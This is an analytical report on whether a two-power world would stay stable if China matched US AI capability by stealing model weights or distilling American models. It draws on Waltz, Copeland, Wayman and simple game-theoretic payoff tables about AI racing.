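# Bipolar stability and a US–China AI parity produced by theft

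## The question and the ideas it rests on

Bipolar stability is the idea that a world with two great powers is less prone to major war than a world with several. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the idea its best-known form during the Cold War, when the two powers were the United States and the Soviet Union. The obvious pair today is the United States and China, and much of their rivalry concerns artificial intelligence. American companies have mostly led in AI, and American officials accuse Chinese firms of catching up by stealing technology. The question is whether having two great powers would still make major war less likely if one had matched the other in AI through theft.

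Suppose Chinese intelligence officers copy the weights of the best American model, the file of numbers that holds everything the model learned in training. An American company spent years and a great deal of money producing that file. Now both governments can run the same model on their own machines for military planning, weapons research or hacking. Does the theft make the two countries more or less likely to fight each other?

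Parity produced by theft could make conflict less likely or more likely. If a lead in AI tempts the leading country to press its advantage, or frightens the country behind into acting before the gap widens, then closing the gap removes a reason to fight. But the theft would end the American lead suddenly and give the United States a new reason to distrust China, and the Americans might not discover it for months.

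The case is hypothetical. Reported weaknesses in the security of US AI companies make such a theft plausible, but they are not evidence that one has happened. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on the five-level scale for protecting model weights set out by RAND (2024), an American research organization. According to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, defenses at that level can deter criminals but may not stop a capable state such as China. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the Financial Times report relies on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not independently confirm it.

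### Great powers, fear and deterrence

A great power is a state so strong that every other strong state has to take it into account when planning for its own safety. A bipolar international system has two great powers, each far stronger than any third state; a multipolar system has three or more. Scholars disagree on whether today's world is bipolar. Some see the United States and China as its two poles, while others hold that the United States is still much stronger than any other state. This report assumes that the two countries are the poles.

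The two powers in a bipolar world need not be equal. The United States and the Soviet Union were never equals in wealth, but their world was bipolar. Parity means rough equality between two rivals in a particular capability, which here is AI unless stated otherwise. Parity by theft is parity that the trailing side reached by taking the leader's models, methods or outputs without permission.

Waltz's theory is about the number of great powers, so a change in who owns which technology matters to it only indirectly. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz called nuclear weapons perhaps the greatest change in the means of war in history, but held that they did not change the basic structure of international politics. If he is right, then presumably the theft of an AI model would also change that structure only if it changed the number of great powers. This extends Waltz's reasoning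 to a case he did not discuss, and readers who think AI is more transformative than nuclear weapons will not accept it.

Two states that want no war can still fear each other. Waltz, in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), traces this fear to anarchy, by which he means that no authority above states has a monopoly on legitimate force, so each state must look after its own security. Anarchy produces the security dilemma, the idea that the steps that make one state safer usually make others less safe, which Waltz credits to a 1950 article by John Herz. When a state builds up its forces purely for defense, its neighbor cannot be sure of that and builds up in turn, and the first state takes this response as proof that it was right to worry. AI looks prone to the same spiral, because a model that can find flaws in a country's own software, so that engineers can fix them, can usually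 find flaws in an enemy's software too, and outsiders have trouble telling which use its owner intends.

The spiral is kept from ending in war in large part by deterrence, in which one state dissuades another from attacking by leading it to expect that it would lose more than it gained. Among nuclear powers, deterrence rests on second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. Waltz thought this easier to achieve than most strategists believed, because the mere possibility of retaliation is enough to deter an attacker that could lose everything. Deterrence is under most strain when a government believes that its position is getting worse, since waiting then carries its own risk. An attack made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later is called a preventive attack, and a leader who has just lost an advantage to theft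 might consider one.

Writers on this subject use "stability" in two ways. Some mean that the great powers do not go to war with one another. Others mean that the system itself lasts, with the same number of great powers at the top. A system can have one without the other. Europe's system of several great powers lasted for some three centuries despite many wars among them, whereas the Soviet-American system lasted less than half a century and ended without open war between the two. In this report, "stability" means the absence of war between the great powers, and "endurance" means the survival of the system.

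This standard is narrow, since arms races, spying, and wars fought through smaller allies are all compatible with it. Waltz accepted this and thought that when two powers overreact to each other, the worst result is money wasted on arms and possibly some limited wars. The standard also leaves out harms that AI could do without any war, such as accidents or use by terrorists. A theft that put a powerful model in more hands could make those harms worse without breaking the peace between the great powers.

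### What there is to steal

Weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware. Compute means the specialized chips and data centers that developers use to train and run AI models. The RAND researchers concentrated on weights because they are the product of all the expensive inputs to training: data, algorithms and compute. Recreating the weights legitimately takes every one of those inputs, but a thief needs only enough compute to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of the network before training starts), and may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. The weights of leading models already ran to terabytes in 2024, which makes their theft easier to notice than the theft of a document.

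A stolen copy of a model's weights can do whatever the original can, and the thief can run it without the restrictions and monitoring that the company places on its customers. But the thief does not get the company's later models or the data centers it uses to run the current one.

Companies can also lose know-how to theft. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND treat this as a separate security problem in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). They define algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, and report that across language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That is close to a threefold gain each year, so a country short of chips could do much more with them if it stole a year's worth of someone else's methods. A company can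 keep its model weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents and researchers' memories, and an employee can give one away in casual conversation. Stolen insights improve the thief's chance of training a good model, though the training still takes compute and time.

Distillation involves no break-in: developers put questions to a strong "teacher" model and train a "student" model on its answers. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents from November 2026, gives a small example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The student keeps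 its own weights but picks up much of the teacher's behavior, mostly on the kinds of question the developers thought to ask. According to Reuters, the method cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, but it can preserve selected skills in a smaller system that is cheaper to run.

A government that copies weights has the model itself, while a company that distills has a partial likeness of it. Public argument uses "theft" for both. Distillation is a standard technique that companies routinely use on their own models to make cheaper versions for customers, so the dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing over 16 million exchanges out of its Claude models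 through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a broader charge against Chinese developers, including Alibaba, and added that they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own efforts.

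These are accusations by interested parties, and they concern distillation, not the copying of weights. The definition of parity by theft given above counts distillation without permission as theft, but that is a choice of wording, not a legal finding. The opening case uses weights because copying them comes closest to giving both governments the same thing.

### Three kinds of clarity

Much of the dispute depends on what each government knows about the other. "Clarity" can mean several different things, which this report separates to sort the arguments. Waltz does not make this distinction, although each part of it has some basis in what he wrote.

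Clarity about the rival means knowing which state is the threat. In a world of two great powers, Waltz wrote, "who is a danger to whom is never in doubt". When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman could not dismiss the Koreans as a faraway people of no concern to Americans, the way the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain had dismissed the Czechoslovaks in 1938.

Clarity about strength means being able to estimate how one's capability compares with the rival's. Waltz argued in 2000 that uncertainty about comparative strength multiplies as the number of great powers grows. With two powers there is one pair to compare, and with five there are ten, plus the uncertainty about how well any coalition would hold together. But a state with only one rival can still misjudge that rival's strength. In the late 1950s many American politicians feared that the Soviet Union was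 ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it was not.

Clarity about consequences means knowing that war would be ruinous whoever was stronger. Once both superpowers had second-strike forces, leaders in Washington and Moscow knew that a war could destroy their cities no matter which side had more warheads. Waltz thought politicians who have to ask whether they would lose one city or two stop taking risks and look for ways to avoid them.

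If China stole American model weights, the identity of each side's rival would probably be at least as clear as before. Strength could become much harder to judge, because the Americans might not know whether the copying had succeeded, and the Chinese would not know what newer model the Americans had kept back. Nuclear weapons would still make the consequences about as clear as they do now, unless AI gave one side a way to disarm the other. So the argument that "bipolarity brings clarity" could hold for the rival's identity but not for its strength.

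### The views in dispute

Waltz's theory starts from how strength is distributed among states and does not cover how they acquired it. He did not write it about AI, and few published works apply it to both AI and stolen technology. Answering the question requires combining Waltz with writing on nuclear strategy, AI competition and computer security. Many of the links between them are inferences that no single author has defended, so they deserve less confidence than the claims they connect.

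The US government has tended to see AI as a race instead. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI action plan "Winning the AI Race", and Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticizes the government for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. If AI is such a contest, a stolen model simply means the US has lost ground to China, and it seems perverse to suggest that the theft might make relations between them more stable.

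Waltz argued that two great powers watch each other closely and respond promptly, which leaves less room for the miscalculations that start major wars. Some who write about AI think parity would calm the rivalry because neither government could hope to dominate the other. Others think a close race is more dangerous and prefer a clear lead for one side, usually the United States. A third group thinks the AI balance matters much less than either camp supposes, so long as both countries can still destroy each other with nuclear weapons. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each power is deterred from seeking AI dominance because its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

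People who hold these views disagree partly about war and partly about AI. To settle the disagreement about AI, they need to know whether a stolen model would make China the equal of the United States, whether either government could tell how strong the other had become, and whether the technology would change slowly enough for a balance to form.

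## Waltz's argument that two powers keep the peace

Many writers in the early 1960s thought that a world of two hostile superpowers was dangerous because no third state could hold the balance. Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the generation before Waltz, preferred the older European system of several powers. He thought its shifting alliances made governments careful by keeping them unsure of the odds. In *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, Waltz (1964) argued that having two superpowers made the world more stable. He developed the theory behind this argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) and restated it in 1988, when he also credited much of the peace to nuclear weapons.

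### Self-help

Waltz's argument begins with anarchy, under which each state must rely on what he calls self-help. Morgenthau had explained conflict partly by a human appetite for power, but Waltz assumed only that states want to survive. He treated power as a means to that end, and thought a state could have too much of it as well as too little. A weak state may tempt an attacker, and a very strong one may frighten others into arming and joining forces against it. One can infer from what Waltz wrote about arms that a large American lead in AI would not automatically make Americans safer, because it would also alarm China.

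Waltz thought such a theory could explain why wars keep recurring among tribes, empires and nations with very different beliefs and governments, but not why any one war breaks out. To explain a particular war, in his view, one has to look at the situation, the leaders and the dealings between the states concerned. We can use the theory to compare how often to expect war with two great powers and with five, but not to work out whether a particular theft would lead to shooting. At most, it supports the claim that a shock of that kind is less likely to end in war when there are two great powers than when there are several.

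### Balancing without allies

A threatened state can build up its own economy and forces, or it can look for allies. Waltz wrote in 2000 that states depend on both when there are more than two great powers. Allies share a fear but seldom all the same aims, so their joint strategy is a compromise. A government that may need new allies next year also has to avoid offending them now. If the two camps are evenly matched, neither can risk losing a member, so in a crisis the weakest or most reckless ally can set policy for the rest.

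Waltz illustrates this with 1914. Austria-Hungary wanted to punish Serbia, and Germany had to march with it because Austria-Hungary's collapse would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe. Russia was tied to France in the same way, because a German victory over France would also have been a defeat for Russia. Any of these countries could draw its partners into war, but none could restrain them.

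He contrasts this with 1956, when Britain and France attacked Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal, hoping the United States would have to go along once the operation had begun. The United States refused and put heavy financial pressure on Britain. The alliance survived because Britain and France needed American protection far more than the United States needed theirs.

This step works only if each great power knows that it can do without its allies, and a rough idea of relative strength is enough for that. In 1956 the American government could know that it was far stronger than Britain and France, which nobody doubted, without an exact comparison of its forces with the Soviet Union's.

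This step in Waltz's argument fits today's AI rivalry less well. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and American companies train their models on them. Taiwan is not a formal ally of the United States, but losing it would hurt American AI in a way that losing French support in 1956 did not hurt American power. Waltz's contrast between 1914 and 1956 depends on whether the leading state can spare its smaller partner, and in this one respect Taiwan looks more like Austria-Hungary than like Britain. The comparison is limited, since Taiwan is much weaker than China and has little reason to start a war. But Washington might find it hard to stay out of a quarrel over Taiwan.

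### Prompt answers and overreaction

Waltz summed up the two-power world as "Self-dependence of parties, clarity of dangers, certainty about who has to face them". Clarity here means knowing who the rival is, which does not require an accurate estimate of its strength.

Waltz argues that two competing powers respond quickly to each other because each knows who its rival is. A loss for one looks like a gain for the other, so neither can ignore an event in the hope that someone else will handle it. Waltz traces a series of such responses through the early Cold War. When communist guerrillas fought in Greece, Truman announced American support for governments resisting them. When the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe, the United States responded with the Marshall Plan of economic aid and then with a defense treaty. The Soviet Union in turn set up its own organization of communist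 parties and its own alliance, the Warsaw Pact. When the Western powers planned a West German government, the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin.

With several great powers, an ambitious state can hope that its opponents will fail to unite. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor in 1914, and later Hitler both hoped for this and learned too late that they were wrong. Waltz concludes from such cases that when states' interests conflict, the absence of crises is more worrying than their presence. A crisis happens because one state has decided to resist what another is trying to do, so if there is no crisis, perhaps nobody is resisting.

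In 1964, Waltz counted the frequent crises of the Cold War among the safeguards of its peace. He also argued that no part of the world lay outside the competition, so neither side could make a large gain unnoticed. The two sides competed in many fields at once, including economic growth and technology as well as arms. And both were so far ahead of everyone else that they could absorb large changes. China's turn to communism in 1949 was a heavy loss for the United States, but the Americans could still balance the Soviet Union. If the United States could lose China as a friend without losing its position, it could perhaps lose a lead in AI models without feeling cornered. This is less reassuring the more of a country's power one expects AI to supply.

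When two powers each respond to everything the other does, they will sometimes respond too strongly. Waltz accepts this weakness. He regards miscalculation as the typical danger of a multipolar world and overreaction as the typical danger of a bipolar one, and he thinks miscalculation is worse. Powers that miscalculate dismiss an early threat, or expect someone else to meet it, until the rising state endangers the whole order and the others can stop it only by a great war. Powers that overreact buy more arms and fight limited wars, but they meet challenges while the challenges are small.

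Waltz adds that two rivals can correct themselves. Each has only one opponent to study, so each can clearly see the rewards of a measured response and the penalties for a rash one. He cites the United States and the Soviet Union, which were isolationist by tradition and known for impulsive behavior, but were cautious whenever it counted.

Waltz's view that overreaction is the lesser evil is easier to accept from inside a great power. The wars in Korea and Vietnam killed several million people, and he passes over such deaths quickly. He also assumes that a government that overreacts will buy weapons or fight in a third country. A government that overreacted to the theft of an AI model might instead attack the data centers where the thief was running it. Waltz's account of overreaction does not cover such an attack on the rival's own territory.

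A prompt response also depends on knowing that something has happened. The world knew of North Korea's invasion of the South within hours. But copying a file leaves the original in place, so the American government might not know that a theft had occurred, and knowing who its rival is would then help it little.

Waltz also thought that the separation of the American and Soviet economies helped to keep the peace, because two continental states that did little business with each other had less to quarrel about and could leave each other alone. The United States and China, by contrast, trade hundreds of billions of dollars in goods a year, and their AI industries overlap. Chinese companies have built models using American-designed chips and, according to their American competitors, the answers of American models. On Waltz's account, these ties give the two countries more to quarrel about, including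 distillation, though many liberal theorists hold that trade makes war less likely.

### Where estimates of strength come in

A smaller part of Waltz's argument concerns judging strength. In 1979 he held that a government can size up a single rival's forces more accurately than it can guess how strong a group of countries will prove and whether the group will hold together. A great power that relies on its own efforts against one opponent therefore has the easier problem. Citing the historian Geoffrey Blainey, Waltz also held that uncertainty and the errors that come with it cause wars, whereas Morgenthau had thought uncertainty made governments careful. Waltz repeated the point in 2000, when he wrote that uncertainty multiplies with the number of powers.

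Having one rival reduces the number of estimates a government has to make, but it does not make the one that remains more accurate, as the American alarm over Soviet missiles in the late 1950s showed.

Governments and citizens tend to judge a country's strength by things they can count. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* (1984) cites a study in which Alcock and Newcombe asked students and other citizens in Canada and Latin America how powerful various countries were. National income and military spending both predicted the answers very well. This suggests why Cold War rivals could form at least a rough idea of each other's strength, although popular impressions are not intelligence estimates. Neither income nor military spending would reveal a stolen AI model.

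Blainey's main finding was that wars tend to begin when two states disagree about which of them is stronger. A secret theft could produce such a disagreement. The Americans, unaware of the theft, might think they were well ahead, while the Chinese thought the gap had closed. Either government might then take a firmer line in a dispute than it would if both had the same information.

### What nuclear weapons add

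In the second half of the 1988 article, Waltz turns to a separate cause of peace, nuclear weapons. He considered bipolarity a major reason for the "long peace" (the historian John Lewis Gaddis's name for the absence of war between the superpowers), but found it hard to believe that it was the whole explanation. The two governments distrusted each other so deeply that in an earlier age one crisis or another might well have drawn them into war, and he concluded that nuclear weapons had prevented this.

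With conventional weapons, leaders can believe that their country may win and that, if it loses, it will survive the defeat. The two world wars should have taught them otherwise, as should the fact that opposing coalitions stopped France under Louis XIV and Napoleon, and Germany under Wilhelm II and Hitler, from dominating Europe. Expansionist leaders still persuaded themselves that they were clever enough to avoid the same defeat. With nuclear weapons, the closer a country comes to winning something important, the more reason its opponent has to use them.

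Waltz argues that a sensible attacker can strike a conventional opponent if it will probably succeed, but must be sure of success against a nuclear one. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying every enemy missile before launch still runs a one in twenty chance of losing its cities, and hardly any goal is worth that risk. Uncertainty therefore helps to keep the peace between nuclear states, although Waltz counts it as a cause of war between conventionally armed ones.

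Waltz distinguishes between relative and absolute weapons, citing a 1946 book by the American strategist Bernard Brodie. Conventional weapons are relative. The safety a thousand tanks provide depends on the number and quality of the neighbor's tanks and on each side's strategy, economy and leaders, so governments have to keep comparing their strength. Nuclear weapons are absolute because a country can have enough of them. Once it has a second-strike capability, more warheads neither make it safer nor make its rival less safe. If a hundred surviving warheads could destroy the attacker's cities, it makes no difference whether the attacker has one thousand warheads or five thousand, unless the extra four thousand would let it destroy those hundred first.

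States that rely on relative weapons need to know how their strength compares with their rivals', because their safety depends on this and a wrong estimate may mean a lost war. States with absolute weapons can manage if they know the consequences of war.

The superpowers did not always act as though they believed this. They kept building warheads long after both had second-strike forces. Waltz called that a puzzle and thought the explanation lay inside the two countries, not in the international system. A critic can reply that the buildup counts against his argument. The people who paid for thousands of extra warheads presumably thought comparisons between arsenals still mattered, and if they did, they may have been less deterred in a crisis than Waltz supposed.

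Waltz did not say which class AI would belong to, but most of its military uses look relative. A model that finds software flaws is valuable if it finds them before the enemy repairs them, and a planning system helps a commander if it plans better or faster than the enemy's. Nobody has identified an amount of AI that would be enough regardless of what the rival had. A US–China rivalry in AI would then resemble a conventional one, with each side constantly comparing its capabilities with the other's, but it would exist alongside a nuclear balance in which such comparisons matter much less. Waltz's condition for that balance was that no state improve its forces enough to disarm another in a first strike, and the political scientist James Fearon is among those who have asked whether AI could undermine that condition.

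If nuclear weapons account for most of the peace, the number of great powers matters less than the title of Waltz's 1964 article suggests. Waltz came close to saying so when he wrote that the probability of major war between nuclear states approaches zero, without specifying how many such states there could be. He had already defended the gradual spread of nuclear weapons in a 1981 work subtitled *More May Be Better*. His work therefore leaves it unclear how peaceful two great powers would be without nuclear weapons, and critics have mostly focused on that gap.

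### Deutsch and Singer on ties and attention

The political scientists Karl Deutsch and David Singer published the best-known opposing argument, *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, in the same year as Waltz's first article. In Wayman's summary, they thought multipolar systems were more likely to stay peaceful because of cross-cutting ties. When there are only two great powers, every dispute sets the same two camps against each other, and each comes to see the other simply as the enemy. When there are several, an opponent on one issue can be a partner on another, so hostility is less likely to harden.

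Deutsch and Singer also based an argument on governments' limited attention. With two great powers, each can give all its attention to the other, while with five, each has on average a quarter for each of the others. They thought that dividing attention would slow arms races of the kind that the English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson had described. In Richardson's model, each side adds weapons in proportion to its rival's stock and cuts back in proportion to the burden of its own. If the strength of the reaction, *k*, and the strength of the restraint, *a*, are the same for both sides, their arsenals grow without limit when *k* is larger than *a* and level off when it is smaller. A government that divides its attention has a lower *k* toward each rival, so a runaway race between any two powers becomes less likely.

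The arithmetic supports Deutsch and Singer less than it seems to. If all five powers are arming at the same pace, each reacts to four rivals at a quarter of the strength, and the four quarters add up to the original *k*. In this simple version of the model, divided attention slows the arms race only if some of the other powers are not rivals or are not arming. The argument about attention therefore depends on the argument about cross-cutting ties and gives it little independent support.

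Deutsch and Singer agreed with Waltz that two powers watch each other more closely than five would, but they expected this to feed hostility and arms races. Waltz replied that divided attention breeds miscalculation and lets an aggressor get started. His argument is persuasive if overreaction is the lesser evil, as he believed, but readers who doubt that have good reason to take Deutsch and Singer seriously.

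Wayman thinks the two sides were partly talking about different things. He calls a system power bipolar when two hostile states are so much stronger than the rest that they can defend themselves without help, and cluster bipolar when most states belong to two hostile camps, with few or none in between. A system can be one without the other. In the Second World War almost every state had joined one of two camps, but Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union depended on one another. By the early 1970s the two superpowers were still far stronger than Europe, but the camps had loosened, more in trade than in formal alliances.

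He tested the two ideas on data about the major powers from 1816 to 1965 from the Correlates of War project, which compiles records of wars and national capabilities. When two states held most of the power, wars were smaller in both the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Tight opposing alliances were associated with more war in the twentieth century but not in the nineteenth. The results support Waltz fairly well on power, and Deutsch and Singer fairly well on alliances.

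These are correlations among a handful of states, and the superpowers dominated the world for only the last twenty of the 150 years. The finding about power is also weaker than Waltz's claim, because it shows that wars were smaller, not that there were fewer of them. Wayman argues that wars were smaller because a self-sufficient power can leave a reckless ally isolated until it backs down. That would not limit a war that began between the United States and China themselves.

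If Wayman is right about camps, the countries between them matter a great deal. A state on decent terms with both sides can host talks on neutral ground, as France did for the United States and North Vietnam in 1968, or propose terms that neither side could accept from the other. Ties that cut across camps also have drawbacks, since a state under pressure on one issue can stir up another to split its opponents. Wayman's example is the Soviet Union, which made up for the unpopularity of communism in the Arab world by arming the states most hostile to Israel. Still, if the American government responded to a theft by making its partners cut all ties with Chinese AI companies, it would push the world toward two closed camps without making the United States any less dependent on its own strength. On Wayman's twentieth-century evidence, a move toward closed camps would raise the risk of war.

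### Copeland on decline

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, criticized Waltz in 1996 and developed his own theory in *The Origins of Major War* (2000). Wei's review for Chinese readers, *对大战起源的另一种现实主义解读* ("Another Realist Reading of the Origins of Major War", 2002), describes how Copeland takes what he finds useful from three existing realist accounts of war and proposes a replacement, dynamic differentials theory. This theory explains major wars by changes in states' relative power over time, whereas Waltz compares systems by their number of great powers.

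Copeland's main claim is that the states most likely to start a major war are strong ones that expect to decline, and that whether they dare to depends on how many rivals they have. If a declining power among five of about equal strength beats one neighbor, it comes out of the war exhausted and faces three others that have done no fighting. It will therefore attack only if it is much stronger than each of them. A declining power with one rival faces no such bystanders. Because victory would end the contest, it may risk a preventive attack even if it is only equal to its rival or a little weaker.

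Waltz stressed that a government with one obvious opponent will respond in time. But having one obvious opponent can also help an attacker, who then has only one war to win.

Copeland supports this with three wars from before the nuclear age. Sparta went to war with Athens in 431 BC, fearing the growth of Athenian power. Carthage fought Rome again from 218 BC, after losing Sicily and its command of the sea in their first war. In 1521 France under Francis I went to war with the Habsburg ruler Charles V, who had inherited Spain and the Low Countries and then been elected Holy Roman Emperor. In each case, Copeland argues, two states were stronger than the rest, and the one in decline attacked without being much stronger than its rival.

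Not everyone counts poles the same way. Wayman uses the war between Athens and Sparta as an example of multipolarity, because both cities relied on coalitions for their safety. The war grew out of a dispute between Corcyra, a friend of Athens with a large navy, and Corinth, a wealthy ally of Sparta. Athens could not let Corinth take the Corcyrean fleet, and Sparta could not let Corinth lose. On that reading, the war resembles 1914, with allies pulling the leading powers into a fight, and supports Waltz's argument. The disagreement is hard to settle because it depends on how self-sufficient a state must be to count as a pole, and there are very few ancient cases.

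All three of Copeland's wars took place without nuclear weapons, so they show at most that having two powers does not by itself keep the peace. For the nuclear age, he makes the more limited claim that fear of decline explains why the superpowers ran such risks over Berlin and Cuba. This claim is compatible with the second half of Waltz's 1988 article but harder to reconcile with the first half, where Waltz argues that bipolarity itself has a calming effect.

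In Copeland's theory, the risk of war after the theft of an AI model would depend less on the lead the United States had lost than on what American leaders expected next. If they think they will stay level with China, or get ahead again with the next model, they have little reason to fight over the loss. If they think China will use the stolen model to pull steadily ahead, they lead a declining power and may be tempted to attack despite the current parity, because in a two-power world a declining state can attack even when it is only roughly equal to its rival. In formal models of bargaining, the risk also depends on whether the two sides could reach a settlement that the declining one would trust. The theft might also make China more cautious, since a Chinese government that had expected permanent inferiority would no longer have that reason to take risks.

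### One case, with nuclear weapons in it

Most of the modern evidence for bipolar stability comes from the Cold War, the only period in recent centuries that nearly everyone agrees was bipolar. Several other possible causes of peace were also present. Both powers had nuclear weapons for most of that time, both remembered the Second World War, and they traded little with each other. Historians therefore cannot tell from this case alone whether bipolarity or one of these other conditions kept the peace.

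The timing of events gives some hints about whether bipolarity or nuclear weapons kept the peace. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and the Berlin blockade ended without war. This slightly favors bipolarity, though the Soviet Union was exhausted and facing an American atomic monopoly, so it had other reasons for restraint. The crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962 came while the Soviet Union still had few missiles able to reach American cities. Direct confrontations on that scale became rarer once both sides could plainly survive a first strike and retaliate, which fits the nuclear explanation better. The nuclear explanation also better fits the period after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, when there were no longer two superpowers and the great powers still did not go to war with one another.

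Wayman writes that Soviet and American troops avoided combat with each other, but Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft in Korea. Both governments knew this and kept quiet because they judged it safer. An American president who discovered a theft of AI models could also decide to keep quiet.

Critics also point to the way the Cold War ended. Waltz wrote in 1988 that the Cold War would last as long as the structure of postwar politics did. By the end of 1989 Soviet leaders were giving up control of Eastern Europe, while their country was still one of the two superpowers. Lebow (1994), in *The Long Peace, the End of the Cold War, and the Failure of Realism*, argues that realists could account for this only after the event. In his view anarchy does not dictate how states behave. He argues that leaders who feared its consequences deliberately changed their policies to escape them, and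 he sees the community that the democratic industrial countries have built among themselves as evidence of their success.

Waltz answered that the Cold War had ended only when the bipolar structure disappeared, as he had predicted in 1988. This conflicts with his 1993 article, *The Emerging Structure of International Politics*, which argued that bipolarity had survived in an altered form because Russia could still look after its own defense and no new great power had yet arisen. Either bipolarity outlasted the Cold War and that prediction failed, or in 1993 Waltz misjudged the number of great powers, the one thing a user of his theory has to count.

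## The view that parity would calm the rivalry, and the case for a lead

The case for parity and the case for a lead both start from the fear of losing. That fear might lead two evenly matched governments to stop racing, or it might make them speed up. Most writers on either side mention theft, but few base their argument on it.

### Why a close race might be worth less

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1, and many Americans concluded that their country had to race harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, drew the opposite conclusion. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent starts at the beginning, may reasonably run. Two runners who start level should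 call the race off if they can agree to, since neither has a lead to give up.

In the AI version, the winner dominates the other country economically and militarily. Suppose a government values dominance at 100, being dominated at −300 and an agreement to stop at 0. If it has a 95 percent chance of winning, racing is worth 80 on average. If its chance is 50 percent, racing is worth −100, and the government should prefer the agreement.

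One objection is that AI has no finish line, and a bigger lead may bring ever bigger rewards. Goldstein and Salib call this momentum. In their example, a model 5 percent better than the rival's wins an extra 5 percent of world output, and a model 10 percent better wins an extra 20 percent. They think this helps their case because the first five points of advantage bring 5 percent and the next five bring 15, so countries that are level gain least from pushing ahead, and the rival can cancel the gain by spending as much. If losses mirror gains, a country ten points behind has a strong reason to catch up, because closing half the gap recovers 15 percent of world output. Both countries would then race hardest when the gap was wide, and a theft that closed it would take some pressure off both.

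This argument depends on governments looking only one step ahead. A government that expects AI to start improving itself may be aiming for a lead of thirty points, in which case the small reward for the first five will not deter it. Economists who study contests with a fixed prize also generally find that evenly matched rivals try hardest, because a little extra effort is then most likely to change the result.

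The argument also depends on a truce being available. Goldstein and Salib say that if winning and losing are the only options, both countries should race as hard as they can. The truce they propose is a joint laboratory run by an American and a Chinese chief executive, with control and tax revenue shared equally. It would have to stay ahead of every other laboratory, so that neither government needed to worry much about what the other was doing elsewhere. Without something like it, two evenly matched countries would have no reason to slow down, by Goldstein and Salib's reasoning.

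They mention theft only once, when they report OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek had distilled its model from GPT-4o. OpenAI published no evidence for this. They take the claim as a reason to doubt that Chinese laboratories could build leading models from scratch, and therefore that the two countries were level. Their case for a truce still seems to apply to stolen parity, since it rests on each country's chance of losing, however that chance arose. But both governments would have to expect the parity to last. If China could copy an American model but could not have built it, the Americans might expect to regain a large lead with their next release, and would have little reason to stop racing.

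### Why theft might make winning worth less

Some people who work on AI policy argue informally that theft could also calm a race. If the loser can steal the winner's model, the winner's lead is brief and losing is less frightening. Better protection of model weights would then make winning more valuable and losing worse, which gives both countries more reason to race.

Suppose a lasting lead is worth 100 to the country that has it and −100 to the other, and both value parity at 0. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 10 because it uses up money and chips and leads the country to neglect safety work. If only one country races, it gets the lead. If both race, each has an even chance of getting it.

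Without theft, a country gains 90 by racing if its rival stays out. If the rival races, staying out means a certain loss of 100, while racing gives an even chance of gaining or losing 100, minus the cost of racing, for an average loss of 10. Racing is again better by 90. So each country races whatever the other does, and both end up 10 worse off on average than if neither had raced.

Now suppose the loser steals the winner's model with probability *t*, which puts the two back at parity. A win is then worth 100 × (1 − *t*) on average, and the gain from racing falls to 100 × (1 − *t*) − 10, whether or not the rival races.

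| Chance that the loser steals the model | Average worth of a win | Gain from racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 90 |
| 50% | 50 | 40 |
| 80% | 20 | 10 |
| 95% | 5 | −5 |

Racing stops being worthwhile once the chance of theft passes 90 percent. If companies in both countries improved their security enough to cut that chance from 95 to 50 percent, racing would go from a small loss to a gain of 40. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the table only shows that the effect is possible and that theft has to be nearly certain before it stops a race.

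The table also applies only if each country can steal from the other. If instead China succeeds 80 percent of the time and the United States never does, an American win is worth 20 to the United States on average, while a defeat is still worth −100. If China races, the United States does 50 better by racing than by staying out, compared with 10 when both can steal. China also does 50 better by racing if the United States races, and 90 better if it does not. Theft in one direction therefore leaves both countries with a strong reason to race. This case matters most here because the accusations concern Chinese theft of American technology.

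Americans have little need to steal Chinese AI models today. Most Chinese AI companies let anyone download their best models, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours. They might not release a model that the Chinese government considered decisive.

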